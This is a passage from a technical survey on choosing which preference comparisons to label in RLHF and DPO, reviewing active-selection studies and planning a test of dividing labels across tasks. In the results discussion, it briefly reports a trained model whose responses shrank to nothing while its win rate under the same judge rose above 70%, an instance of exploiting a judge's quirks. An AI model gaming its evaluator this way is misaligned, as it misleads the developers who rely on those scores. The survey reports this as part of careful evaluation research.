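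*PAC* (2026) also treats tasks as the options of a bandit, but keeps a probability distribution over each task's usefulness and samples from it to assign each training example. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, reserves part of each batch for weak application domains and draws the rest from the ordinary mix. It does this because, under uniform sampling, more and more attempts went to tasks the agent had already solved. Chen and Wang take the same precaution of keeping a share for every task when they divide half the label budget equally.

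*Odysseus* (2026) shows that balancing tasks requires choosing what to equalize. It trains a model to play several levels of a Mario game. When the model played each level equally often, easier levels had far more influence because each attempt at them produced more training samples. The developers therefore adjusted the number of attempts so that each level contributed about the same number of samples. A similar issue arises with human raters, since labeling equal numbers of poems and legal contracts takes very different amounts of reading time.

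### A task can be hard for the model and easy for the rater

SEC's formula closely resembles the one for Fisher information. A curriculum's signal is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and a preference label's information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so both are largest at $p = 1/2$. But in a curriculum, $p$ is the probability that the model succeeds, while in preference learning it is the probability that a rater prefers the first response.

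Suppose a model solves a programming task half the time, which makes the task ideal for practice. When one attempt works and the other doesn't, a rater might choose the working program 99% of the time. The factor $p(1-p)$ is then 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of its maximum. One such label can be useful if the reward model hasn't yet learned to favor working programs, but a hundred more will add very little. Now suppose the model always solves a second task, sometimes with a short program and sometimes with a longer, better-explained one. A curriculum would drop this task because every attempt passes the test. But if raters are evenly divided between the two styles, each label carries the maximum weight and provides information that no unit test could.

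Learning progress and regret have the same flaw when they are based on the agent's own score, because they then measure whether the agent is getting better at a known goal. To use either for labelling, a developer would have to apply it to the reward model, for example by measuring how much recent labels on a task have improved its predictions of raters' new verdicts. That requires held-out labels on every task, and if there are few, chance could easily hide a real improvement or produce a false one.

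Timing is another obstacle. SEC revises its choices after every training step, using rewards it would have computed anyway. Raters may take days to return a batch, so a labelling project can change its choice of tasks only a few times. A success rate goes out of date as soon as the model improves, but a label can remain useful for as long as people's preferences stay the same. New labels become more useful, however, if the model's responses no longer resemble the ones that raters compared.

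Curricula fit much better at a later stage of RLHF, when the developer trains the language model against a finished reward model. Feedback is then automatic and cheap, so a method such as SEC could choose which prompts to train on. However, errors in the reward model would affect those choices. If the reward model scores responses erratically on a task that no rater has seen, those errors can produce large advantages, and the curriculum would train the model on that task more often.

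## Whether selection beats random sampling on preference data

Unlike a poor curriculum of practice problems, a poor choice of comparisons wastes raters' time as well as computing time. Several teams have therefore tested active selection on preference labels. Das et al. and Mehta et al. both reported gains with small language models. Later results range from large gains to none, and some selection rules did worse than random sampling.

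### A test that random sampling survived

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection in *online DPO*. In this form of direct preference optimisation, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge labels pairs of them, and the model learns from the labels before it writes the next batch. The random version labels pairs drawn uniformly from these responses. The active version first keeps the prompts where the model's responses have the highest entropy, which means that the model found its own wording hardest to predict. It then takes the pairs with the largest gap in *implicit reward*,

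$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gave it before preference training, and $\beta$ is a constant. If training has made one response ten times as likely and left the other unchanged, the gap is $2.3\beta$.

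The experiment therefore varied the choice of prompts and the choice of pairs together. It covered four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and two datasets, UltraFeedback and the two halves of HH (helpfulness and harmlessness). Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 supplied all the labels in place of human raters. The judge that supplied the labels also measured the win rate, which is how often it preferred the trained model's answer to the answer from before preference training.

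Oh and colleagues report results for 27 combinations of model, data and judge, each run three times. The table shows the number of combinations in which each method had the higher average win rate.

| Judge | Combinations | Random higher | Active higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Beaver, a reward model for safety | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 9 | 4 | 5 |
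| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Selection did worse than random sampling with the GPT-5 judges. Qwen3-1.7B won 85% of its harmlessness comparisons after training on random pairs and 66% after training on selected ones. On UltraFeedback, with the full GPT-5 as judge, Qwen2.5-7B won 55% after training on random pairs and 49% after training on selected ones, so training on the selected pairs left it no better than before.

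Active selection's four largest leads, of 18 to 23 percentage points, all came in combinations where some random runs had failed badly. Oh and colleagues also tested each model on seven standard benchmarks to check whether preference training had damaged its general abilities. In these four combinations, the random runs lost more than nine points of benchmark accuracy on average.

They present this as the main exception to their negative result. On harmlessness, Gemma-2B's accuracy fell 9.6 points with random pairs and Beaver as judge, and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. With active selection, it hardly changed. The win rate can hide such a collapse. When Gemma-2B trained with Beaver, its average response fell from 206 characters to zero by step 500, yet its win rate rose above 70%.

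The full results make this benefit look less reliable. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six combinations with random sampling and in three with active selection. In each case, the spread between runs is consistent with one of the three runs collapsing. If so, six of 81 runs collapsed with random sampling and three of 81 with active selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

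Active selection was also about twenty times slower than random sampling. Each cycle of choosing pairs, labelling them and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random sampling. This difference matters when a model supplies the labels, but much less when people do. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the paper behind the strong reward model in these tests, estimates that each human-annotated pair cost between \$0.10 and \$0.70. If a cycle covers 64 comparisons, the batch size that Oh and colleagues used, the raters would cost between \$6.40 and \$45. The extra 172 seconds of computing would cost about 50 cents even at \$10 an hour. The selection rule tested here saved no labels, but one that saved a tenth of them would cover its extra computing cost.

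Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and they did not control the topic or difficulty of the prompts. Their result is therefore weak evidence about other rules, and no evidence about how to divide labels between kinds of task.

### Gains from choosing prompts and pairs together

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, used a similar set-up and reached the opposite conclusion. In each round, the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 random prompts, which gives 3,000 possible comparisons. The method chose 50 of them to label. It scored each comparison by

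$$\big\lVert \nabla \hat r(x,y_1) - \nabla \hat r(x,y_2) \big\rVert_{V^{-1}}$$

The gradient $\nabla \hat r$ shows how a response's implicit reward depends on the model's parameters, and the matrix $V$ records the directions that earlier labels have covered. The resulting measure is close to the uncertainty $b$ in APO, but uses the network's own gradients instead of fixed features. Lin and colleagues update $V$ after every choice, so the 50 comparisons in a batch differ from one another as well as from earlier ones. They compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers to reduce computation.

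Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO with Gemma-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B on summaries of Reddit posts and long answers to questions. Reward models trained on human judgements supplied the labels and also scored the finished models. The random baseline drew its 50 comparisons from the same kind of pool as ActiveDPO. ActiveDPO led to higher average rewards than random sampling across models and datasets, although the results are shown only as curves. In one setting, the methods' rewards had nearly converged by the last round. Lin and colleagues expect smaller differences between methods when the model is larger or the labels are very noisy.

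Lin and colleagues also tested the rule by Muldrew and colleagues that inspired the one in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. It selects pairs with a large gap in implicit reward, and it did well on Gemma but worse than random sampling on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues suggest that a large gap is useful early on, when the model's estimates are often wrong and a label can correct a confident mistake. Later, a large gap usually means that the model already ranks the two responses correctly. The rule also can't distinguish between pairs at the very start of online DPO, because the current model and the reference model are identical and every gap is zero.

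Both studies used models instead of human raters, whereas Zhao and Jun used the human labels in HH. Each prompt came with two existing responses, so choosing a prompt also meant choosing the pair. They computed features with a fixed 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, trained only a linear reward head, and added labels in batches of 50. The selection rule they tested, their alternative to APO, concentrates labels on comparisons whose winner is still unclear.

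Across 50 random splits of the data, the rule produced more accurate reward models than uniform random sampling and four other active methods, including APO. Zhao and Jun plot the accuracies without stating them in the text, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two other reward models scored the choices. Their rule again did better, but some of the confidence intervals included zero.

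The measure of improvement in this second test can make a small difference look large. It divides the rule's lead over a baseline by the baseline's lead over a randomly chosen response. If a random response scores 10, the baseline's choice scores 12 and the rule's choice scores 12.2, the reported improvement is 10%.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on both halves of HH, using reward models as raters. At each step, they drew 500 prompts at random and had each rule choose between 125 and 1,000 pairs of responses from up to 20,000 candidates. A rule could choose many pairs for one prompt and none for another. They judged each reward model trained on the chosen pairs by how well it ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and by the quality of its top-ranked response.

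Of the selection rules that Shen and colleagues compared, two D-optimal rules did best with all three language models and gave the least varied results between runs. One takes earlier labels into account, and the other uses only the new batch. Both worked better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. Shen and colleagues present the results as curves and mainly rank the rules against one another, so they give no clear figure for how many labels D-optimal selection saves over random sampling.

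### Gains from pairs with a clear winner

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence about pair selection. Each method selected one pair of responses to label for each of the same roughly 60,000 prompts, so only the choice of pair differed. Thirty open-weight models from 12 families wrote the candidate responses. A language model scored each response on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions, and the response with the higher average score was labelled as the preferred one in its pair.

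The two new rules are meant to select pairs of responses with a large difference in quality. An ensemble of small networks estimates each response's reward and how uncertain that estimate is. *DeltaUCB* picks the pair whose rewards could plausibly differ most, given these estimates. *DRTS* draws two plausible sets of rewards and pairs the best response under one with the worst under the other.

Melikidze and colleagues used each set of labels both to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model and to train a reward model. The table shows the gains in percentage points over the starting model. The fine-tuning column averages four benchmarks, and the last column is the score on a test of reward models. Differences below 0.8 points in the fine-tuning column or 2 points in the last column are within the noise.

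| How the pair was chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses likely to be best (DTS) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| A strong response and its closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Large gap (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
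| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Always Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules worked better than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. The older active rules did worse than random sampling. DTS and MaxMinLCB found good responses but often paired two strong ones, which gave the model little contrast to learn from. Choosing the most uncertain comparison did not help fine-tuning either, and its small lead in reward modeling was within the noise.

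The method in the last row always pairs a large model's response with a small one's and assumes that the large model's is better, without asking a judge. It produced the best fine-tuned model in the table. Most of the benefit for fine-tuning therefore came from giving the model a good response and a much worse one, rather than from learning which one a rater prefers. For the reward model, however, this method did far worse than random sampling, while DeltaUCB beat random sampling by six points.

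The fine-tuning gains were also uneven. DRTS beat random sampling by 18 points on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the answers, but by only three on mathematics and two on following instructions. AlpacaEval 2 accounted for more than half of its total lead. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other sets of prompts and with two alternatives to DPO, and the new rules remained among the best. But random pairs, when there were enough of them, did much better with those alternatives than with DPO.

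### Control tasks and crowd workers

The remaining study, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, used 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk or guiding a ball through a maze. Each task had its own reward model. Simulated raters compared two clips of behaviour from the same task, so the study tested pair selection. They answered 60 comparisons per task, with a 5–15% error rate. The baseline used the same kind of reward model but drew its comparisons at random.

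Active selection chose the comparison expected to reveal the most about the reward model. The table shows how much this improved each method's learning curve, measured by how well the reward model predicted new preferences over the whole run.

| How the reward model estimates uncertainty | Gain from selection | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
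| Sampling the last layer's weights | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| The paper's new method, PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection improved three of the five methods, but the best one, PreferenceEKF, did not gain significantly. PreferenceEKF tracks uncertainty in a small subspace of the network's parameters. With active selection, it scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. Its score fell by only about 0.01 with random comparisons, so its better way of fitting the reward model beat the ensemble even when only the ensemble used selected comparisons. The selection rule also mattered. With two simpler rules, based on disagreement and entropy, at least one of the five methods did worse than with random comparisons.

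A further experiment replaced the simulated raters with crowd workers. None of the five methods predicted the workers' choices well, so active selection's advantage on simulated labels did not lead to a useful reward model. The paper attributes the poor predictions to disagreement between the workers, since each method assumes that all the labels reflect one person's reward.

### The studies side by side

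| Study | What the rule chose | Who gave the labels | Random baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Prompts, then pairs | Reward models and GPT-5 | Random pairs of the model's own responses | Random higher in 17 of 27 combinations |
| Lin and colleagues | Prompts and pairs together | Reward models | Random comparisons from the same pool | Higher rewards with selection |
| Zhao and Jun | Prompts with ready-made pairs | People | Random comparisons from the pool | More accurate reward models with selection |
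| Shen and colleagues | Prompts and pairs together | Reward models | Main results rank the rules against one another | D-optimal rules best |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Pairs only | A language model | A random pair for each prompt | In fine-tuning, two rules well above random and three below |
| *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* | Pairs only | Simulated raters, with crowd workers in one experiment | Random pairs of clips | Clear gains for three methods out of five |

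### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from calling very different rules "active selection". Melikidze and colleagues held the prompts, responses and judge fixed, and changing the selection rule moved fine-tuning results from three points below random sampling to eight points above it. The results of Oh and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues are also easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the rule that failed in the first study closely resembles one that did worse than random sampling on Llama-2 in the second.

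Oh and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that modern models have learned so much in pretraining that they need little steering, and that the current model's responses are already so informative that a random pair will do. Neither reason is enough by itself to rule out gains from selection. Melikidze and colleagues found large gains starting from an 8-billion-parameter model, which is larger than any that Oh and colleagues tested. Lin and colleagues also used fresh responses from the current model and found gains. The argument could still hold for much larger models, since no language model trained in these studies had more than 8 billion parameters, and Lin and colleagues saw the differences narrow as models grew.

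The diversity of the responses probably matters more. Oh et al. and Melikidze et al. both looked for pairs with a large predicted gap, but got opposite results. Oh et al. took all their candidates from one small model, so even the widest gap may have been modest. Melikidze et al. used 30 models of very different abilities, which made it easy to find a good answer and a poor one to the same prompt. Oh et al. also predicted the gap from the implicit reward of the model in training, while Melikidze et al. trained a separate ensemble on the labels. No experiment has varied the response diversity and the source of the prediction separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

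Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters pick the worse response more often when the two rewards are close, so a selection rule that seeks close contests will collect more wrong labels than one that seeks large gaps. These errors need not cancel the benefit of selection, since Zhao and Jun found gains with real human labels and a rule that favours unclear winners. Disagreement between people is harder to deal with than random error, because more labels average out one person's mistakes but can't make a single reward fit two people who want different things.

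The size of the labelling budget matters in at least two ways. First, it determines how much of the pool gets labelled. The settings that Oh and colleagues report work out at about 10,000 labelled comparisons for 10,000 prompts, whereas Lin and colleagues had far more room for choice because they labelled only 50 of 3,000 comparisons in each round. Second, the best selection rule can change as labels accumulate. In Zhao and Jun's tests, D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled, while choosing the comparisons closest to a tie started slowly and caught up later. A study that stopped early would therefore favour D-optimal selection, and a longer one might favour choosing near-ties.

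Selection can still help when labels are plentiful. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs steadily helped. This isn't a fair test of selection against random sampling, because people also verified some of the labels and the two sets differed in size.

Finally, the studies measure success differently. Lin and colleagues and Oh and colleagues scored each model with the same judge that had labelled its training data, so a rule could look good by teaching the model the judge's quirks. Gemma-2B's empty responses are an extreme example. Zhao and Jun avoided this problem by testing on held-out human labels and on judges not used in training. Even a real gain in the reward model may not improve the final behaviour. In the control tasks, all five active methods led to policies of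 similar quality, although some of their reward models predicted preferences much better than others.

### No test across tasks

All this evidence concerns the choice of comparisons within a broad pool of prompts or within a single control task. A developer dividing raters' time among, say, legal questions, poems and spreadsheet formulas needs a different experiment. One arm would use a selection rule to divide a fixed number of human preference labels among distinct tasks, and the other would divide the same number evenly. The experiment would then measure performance on tasks that received no labels. A search in December 2026 found no such experiment.

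The studies in the table don't show whether choosing which tasks to label makes preference labels transfer more widely. Even those that chose prompts as well as pairs did not report which kinds of task received the labels. Melikidze and colleagues leave prompt selection to future work. Only Mehta and colleagues' small simulation isolated the choice of prompt, and its reward functions were artificial. The studies that found gains from choosing whole tasks used other kinds of feedback, such as class labels and reference answers. Vu and colleagues divided preference labels among criteria, and Ding and colleagues divided them among personas, but both used simulated raters and neither tested on criteria or personas that had received no labels.

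Other papers each cover one part of the experiment. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) measures transfer between preference domains. It trains a reward model on one domain of helpfulness or harmlessness, using labels from a weaker model, and tests it on the other domains without training on any of their data. But each reward model learns from a single domain, so there is no labeling budget to divide among domains.

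*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) spreads comparisons across many pretraining tasks rather than collecting a similar number on one task. The resulting policy can adapt to a new task after a few more comparisons, which supports labelling a variety of tasks. The paper does not test whether choosing those tasks carefully beats choosing them at random.

*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) splits an annotation budget between training on example answers and reinforcement learning, using training data from the same task as the test. It warns that results are less predictable when general training data must transfer to a held-out task, where performance often does not rise steadily with the budget. One allocation could therefore look better than another at 5,000 labels and worse at 10,000, so a test across tasks would need several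 budget sizes.

The best way to divide labels among tasks may also depend on what the model has already learned. Lin and colleagues divided their data into clusters of similar text and trained two copies of Gemma-2B on different clusters of example answers. When they then trained both copies on each of three clusters of preference data, one cluster gave the second copy its best win rate and the first copy its worst. If the same holds for larger differences between tasks, a division of labels that works for one model could work poorly for another, even if both have the same architecture and users.

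## Running a selection and checking that it helped

A team has to run its own test of task selection because it has no published one to rely on. Suppose it can collect labels on 20 tasks, where a task is a domain of prompts such as legal questions or spreadsheet formulas. It trains two reward models on equal numbers of labels, changing only how it divides the last batch among the tasks.

### A plan for 20 tasks

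Before collecting anything, the team sets aside ten more tasks that will get no training labels. It also writes down its selection rule, including the formula that turns pilot results into label counts, so that nobody can adjust the rule after seeing how it performs. It then collects five batches.

| Batch | Labels | Selection model | Control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 100 per task | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
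| Equal shares, 175 per task | 3,500 | Yes | Yes |
| Shares set by the selection rule | 3,500 | Yes | No |
| More equal shares, 175 per task | 3,500 | No | Yes |
| Test comparisons | 3,000 | No | No |

Each model trains on 9,000 labels. The control model uses uniform sampling, with 450 labels per task. The selection model has at least 275 labels per task, which limits the damage from a bad selection rule, as the equal half does in Chen and Wang's formula. If the target depends on only two tasks, with relevance weights of 0.6 and 0.4, dividing the third batch by relevance brings those two to 2,375 and 1,675 labels.

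The team should choose pairs of responses in the same way for both models, and mix the third and fourth batches in the raters' queue in case the raters' standards drift over the weeks. Each model needs several training runs, which take computing time but no extra labels. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, the standard deviation of accuracy across three runs of the same training was mostly 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, so single runs of the two models could differ by a point by chance.

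The plan takes 15,500 labels in all. Afterwards, the team can train its final reward model on all 12,500 training labels, including the control batch.

A rule based on relevance also needs some labels on the target task, and the team must test on different ones. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights existing preference labels to suit a target. For a target of expert prompts, it used 3,000 comparisons to set the weights and a separate 547 to test the result.

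### How many test comparisons it takes

Suppose the control model picks the rater's preferred response 70% of the time, and the team wants to detect a rise to 72%. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. These requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and the square of their sum is 7.85. If each model judges its own separate set of comparisons, each set needs

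$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.72 \times 0.28}{0.02^2} \approx 8{,}100$$

That is more than 16,000 test labels for the two models, far more than the team has.

Both models should therefore judge the same comparisons, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for language models in general. A comparison that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so much of the luck in drawing the test set cancels out. Suppose one model is right and the other wrong on a tenth of the comparisons. For a gain of 2 points, the selection model must be the one that is right on 6% of all comparisons and the control model on 4%. The difference in their scores on a comparison is then 1, −1 or 0, with a variance of $0.1 - 0.02^2 = 0.0996$. The formula in Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives

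$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.0996}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}950$$

The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on how often the models differ. If they differed on a fifth of the comparisons, the team would need about 3,900. Here the models share 5,500 of their 9,000 training labels, which should keep them fairly similar. Kotawala also warns against taking the sample size from a calculator for separate groups and scaling it down for the correlation between the models. With three of the five tools examined, this shortcut gives about half the number needed.

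The usual significance test for this design is McNemar's, which, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains, uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. When two reward models choose between the same two responses, those items are the pairs on which they pick different winners, and the team can find them without asking a rater. To save labels, it could run both models on 1,950 unlabelled pairs and send raters only the 195 or so on which they disagree. These labels would measure the difference in accuracy between the models but not the accuracy of either, and they would be of little use for testing a third model, so a fully labelled test set is still worth having.

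With 3,000 test comparisons, the team can put 200 on each of the ten held-out tasks and 50 on each of the 20 labelled ones. The 2,000 on held-out tasks are just enough to detect the 2-point gain if they are independent, but comparisons that share a prompt are not independent. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test tripled after accounting for the many questions that shared a passage.

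Comparisons are also grouped by task. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of a knowledge test as groups, the number of gaps between neighbouring models that the test was too small to resolve rose from four out of nine to six. Suppose the benefit of selection varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error of the average gain over ten tasks is then about 1.4 points, compared with 0.7 if chance variation in the comparisons were the only source of error. With a 2-point average gain, the team could still conclude that selection helped on these ten tasks, but this would be weak evidence that it would help on another task. Spreading the same 2,000 comparisons over 40 held-out tasks would reduce the standard error to about 0.9.

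### Why whole tasks must be held out

To measure transfer, the team has to test on tasks that supplied no labels, where accuracy can be much lower than on the 20 labelled tasks. Testing only on new prompts from the labelled tasks would mostly measure how much a task improves when it gets more labels of its own.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* measured the difference by training reward models on one dataset and testing them on another of the same kind, using three datasets for helpfulness and three for harmlessness. Some models were trained on a dataset's original labels and others on labels predicted by a smaller model. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the original labels.

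| Test set | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 67.8 (Anthropic Helpful), 71.3 (UltraFeedback) |
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6 | 61.0 (HelpSteer3), 64.7 (UltraFeedback) |
| UltraFeedback | 77.3 | 73.5 (HelpSteer3), 71.5 (Anthropic Helpful) |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 | 64.9 (PKU-SafeRLHF), 70.2 (RAIL) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3 | 92.6 (Anthropic Harmless), 96.5 (RAIL) |
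| RAIL | 91.1 | 90.2 (Anthropic Harmless), 81.2 (PKU-SafeRLHF) |

Across this model and Qwen3-8B, moving to another dataset lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points. The drop was 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, both models did better with labels from either of the other datasets than with PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels, so a task's own labels are not always the best for it.

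Testing only on the training dataset would have missed most of this loss. Models trained on labels predicted by a smaller model came within 1.0 point of those trained on original labels when tested on their own dataset. On other datasets, they scored 6.4 points below models trained on original labels from the test dataset. Most of that gap came from the change of dataset, since models trained on original labels also lost 5.2 points when tested on other datasets.

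The datasets differ in several ways, so the study can't show which difference caused the losses. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and GPT-4 supplied the judgements in UltraFeedback. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, changed one thing at a time, using a small Gemma model. Reward models trained on English comparisons were right 62% of the time on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations, compared with 66% for models trained on the translations. Moving from tidy text to ordinary internet posts lowered accuracy by almost 6 points. The loss was far greater when a model trained to score short fragments of argument scored whole essays. Its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.51, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on essays.

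Preferences can also change while the topic stays the same. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 items on chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each item has four responses in different styles, and each response has a prompt for which it is the most suitable. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants the exact legal meaning, while a chatty explanation suits a workshop for teenagers. Language models wrote the responses and prompts, and people checked a fifth of the items.

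None of the 24 reward models Zhou and Li tested did well. The best picked the more suitable of two responses 70% of the time, with about 73% on chat and safety but only 66% on reasoning. No model picked the right response out of four more than 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When a prompt was phrased three ways, the model with the best pairwise accuracy ranked the four responses in the same order only 58% of the time. Zhou and Li did not check whether a higher score leads to a better language model, and real users may express their wishes differently from a model. Even so, a team whose held-out tasks differ only in subject could miss this weakness, so it should include prompts where different readers want different answers to the same question.

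Evidence from robotics is more encouraging. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 human labels on each source task and none on the target task. The main tests, on the Meta-World benchmark, used a simulated arm with three source tasks, such as opening a door or closing a drawer, and one target task. The method represents each labelled comparison by how the two clips of behaviour differ, and learns to place similar differences close together whatever the task. On the target task, it matches unlabelled pairs of clips to labelled source pairs and uses their labels, giving less weight to doubtful matches. It also starts from the reward model learned on the source tasks.

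The method learned new tasks about as well as a standard method trained on simulated preferences for the target task. Performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points when the source and target tasks used different robots. On a physical arm, the method succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at stacking cubes and 6 of 10 at picking up and placing an object, compared with 2 and 1 for PEARL, an earlier transfer method. Ten attempts per task are too few to establish either difference alone, but the combined difference, 13 successes out of 20 against 3, would be unlikely to arise by chance.

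Three source tasks generally worked better than one, and some single sources worked much better than others. But the researchers picked the three at random and gave each the same number of labels. Their results show that preferences can transfer between related tasks, but they don't show that a selection rule would have found better sources. The researchers also expect transfer to be difficult when a new task depends on a quality that no source task involves.

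### A pilot too small to trust

One hundred labels per task give only a rough idea of which tasks need more. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error on a task is 4.6 points. If all 20 tasks had the same true accuracy, the best and worst would typically appear about 17 points apart, and a rule that favours the weakest tasks would be responding to noise. The team can check for this by splitting the pilot in half and calculating the shares from each half. If a task gets a large share from one half and a small one from the other, the pilot has too few labels to justify either share.

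Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which researchers use a pilot study to decide how to divide people between a treatment group and a control group. The group with more variable outcomes should be larger. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, showed that basing the split on a small pilot can be worse than splitting people equally. In their simplest model, with a pilot of 20 people, the equal split is better unless one group's standard deviation is at least 1.43 times the other's. With 50 people, the threshold is 1.23.

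Yamin (2026) simulated designs based on four field experiments in *When and How to Pilot*. In the experiment where an equal split did worst, its variance was 5.6% above the best possible, while allocating people based on a 30-person pilot raised the variance by 72%. In some other designs the expected loss was infinite, because a group whose pilot outcomes were all the same was assigned nobody in the main experiment. Guaranteeing every group the same minimum share prevents this.

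Yamin recommends moving away from equal shares only as far as the pilot justifies. The method finds the range of variances that are still plausible after the pilot, then chooses the split with the smallest worst-case loss over that range. A team choosing tasks could do something similar by averaging the rule's shares with equal ones, giving the rule more weight when the two halves of the pilot agree. Yamin also suggests a pilot of roughly $n^{2/3}$ for a total budget of $n$. For 9,000 labels that is about 430, or 215 for each of two groups. The team here has only 100 pilot labels for each task, which is another reason to stay close to equal shares.

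Some teams may estimate relevance by training small models on different mixes of labels. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that, at standard learning rates, rankings of training datasets from small models only roughly matched those from large models, with a rank correlation below 0.75. Training the small models at lower learning rates brought the rankings closer together.

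### Labels that harm other tasks

More labels on one task can lower accuracy on another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a small Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 labelled further comparisons for a larger one. The study's own training method keeps the larger model's internal representations close to those it had before training. This reduced the average loss on unfamiliar datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points, but the larger model, which matched its teacher on HelpSteer3, was still 2.6 points less accurate on Anthropic Helpful.

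The team's results can look the same whether a task has too few labels or is harmed by labels from other tasks. If the selection model is less accurate on poems than the control model, the cause may be too few poem labels or too many legal ones. Retraining the selection model without the legal labels would help to separate these explanations. If accuracy on poems then rises, the legal labels were harming it. Repeating this for every task takes 20 training runs but no new labels.

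The simplest remedy may be to correct the raters' instructions, for example if legal raters reward caution where everyone else rewards brevity. If people really want different things on the two tasks, the team needs more than one reward model. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains several specialised reward models together and learns how much weight to give each one for a given stretch of behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, this predicted preferences more reliably than a single model.

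### Tasks where raters disagree or cannot judge

A rule that sends labels to the tasks with the most errors will keep choosing tasks where raters disagree, because no number of labels makes their verdicts predictable. One warning sign is that a task takes a growing share of the budget while accuracy on it stays flat.

Repeat ratings can show whether a reward model has room to improve on a task. If each rater has the same probability $q$ of choosing the more popular response on every comparison in the task, two raters agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. If they agree 58% of the time, $q$ is 0.7, so even a perfect reward model would match only 70% of verdicts. A model that already scores 69% on that task can gain at most 1 percentage point, compared with 21 on a task where the ceiling is 90%. The rule should allocate labels according to this gap between accuracy and ceiling. Second ratings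 on 30 pilot comparisons per task would take 600 labels and give only rough ceilings, but they would identify the tasks with the lowest ones.

Raters do not always agree with their own earlier judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their judgements after three days. They chose the same response again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% of cases where they had called it slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated in PRISM, and found that the typical rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of them. Where repeat ratings exist, the team need not reduce them to a single winner. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the share of raters who preferred each response, so a split vote counts as a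 near-tie.

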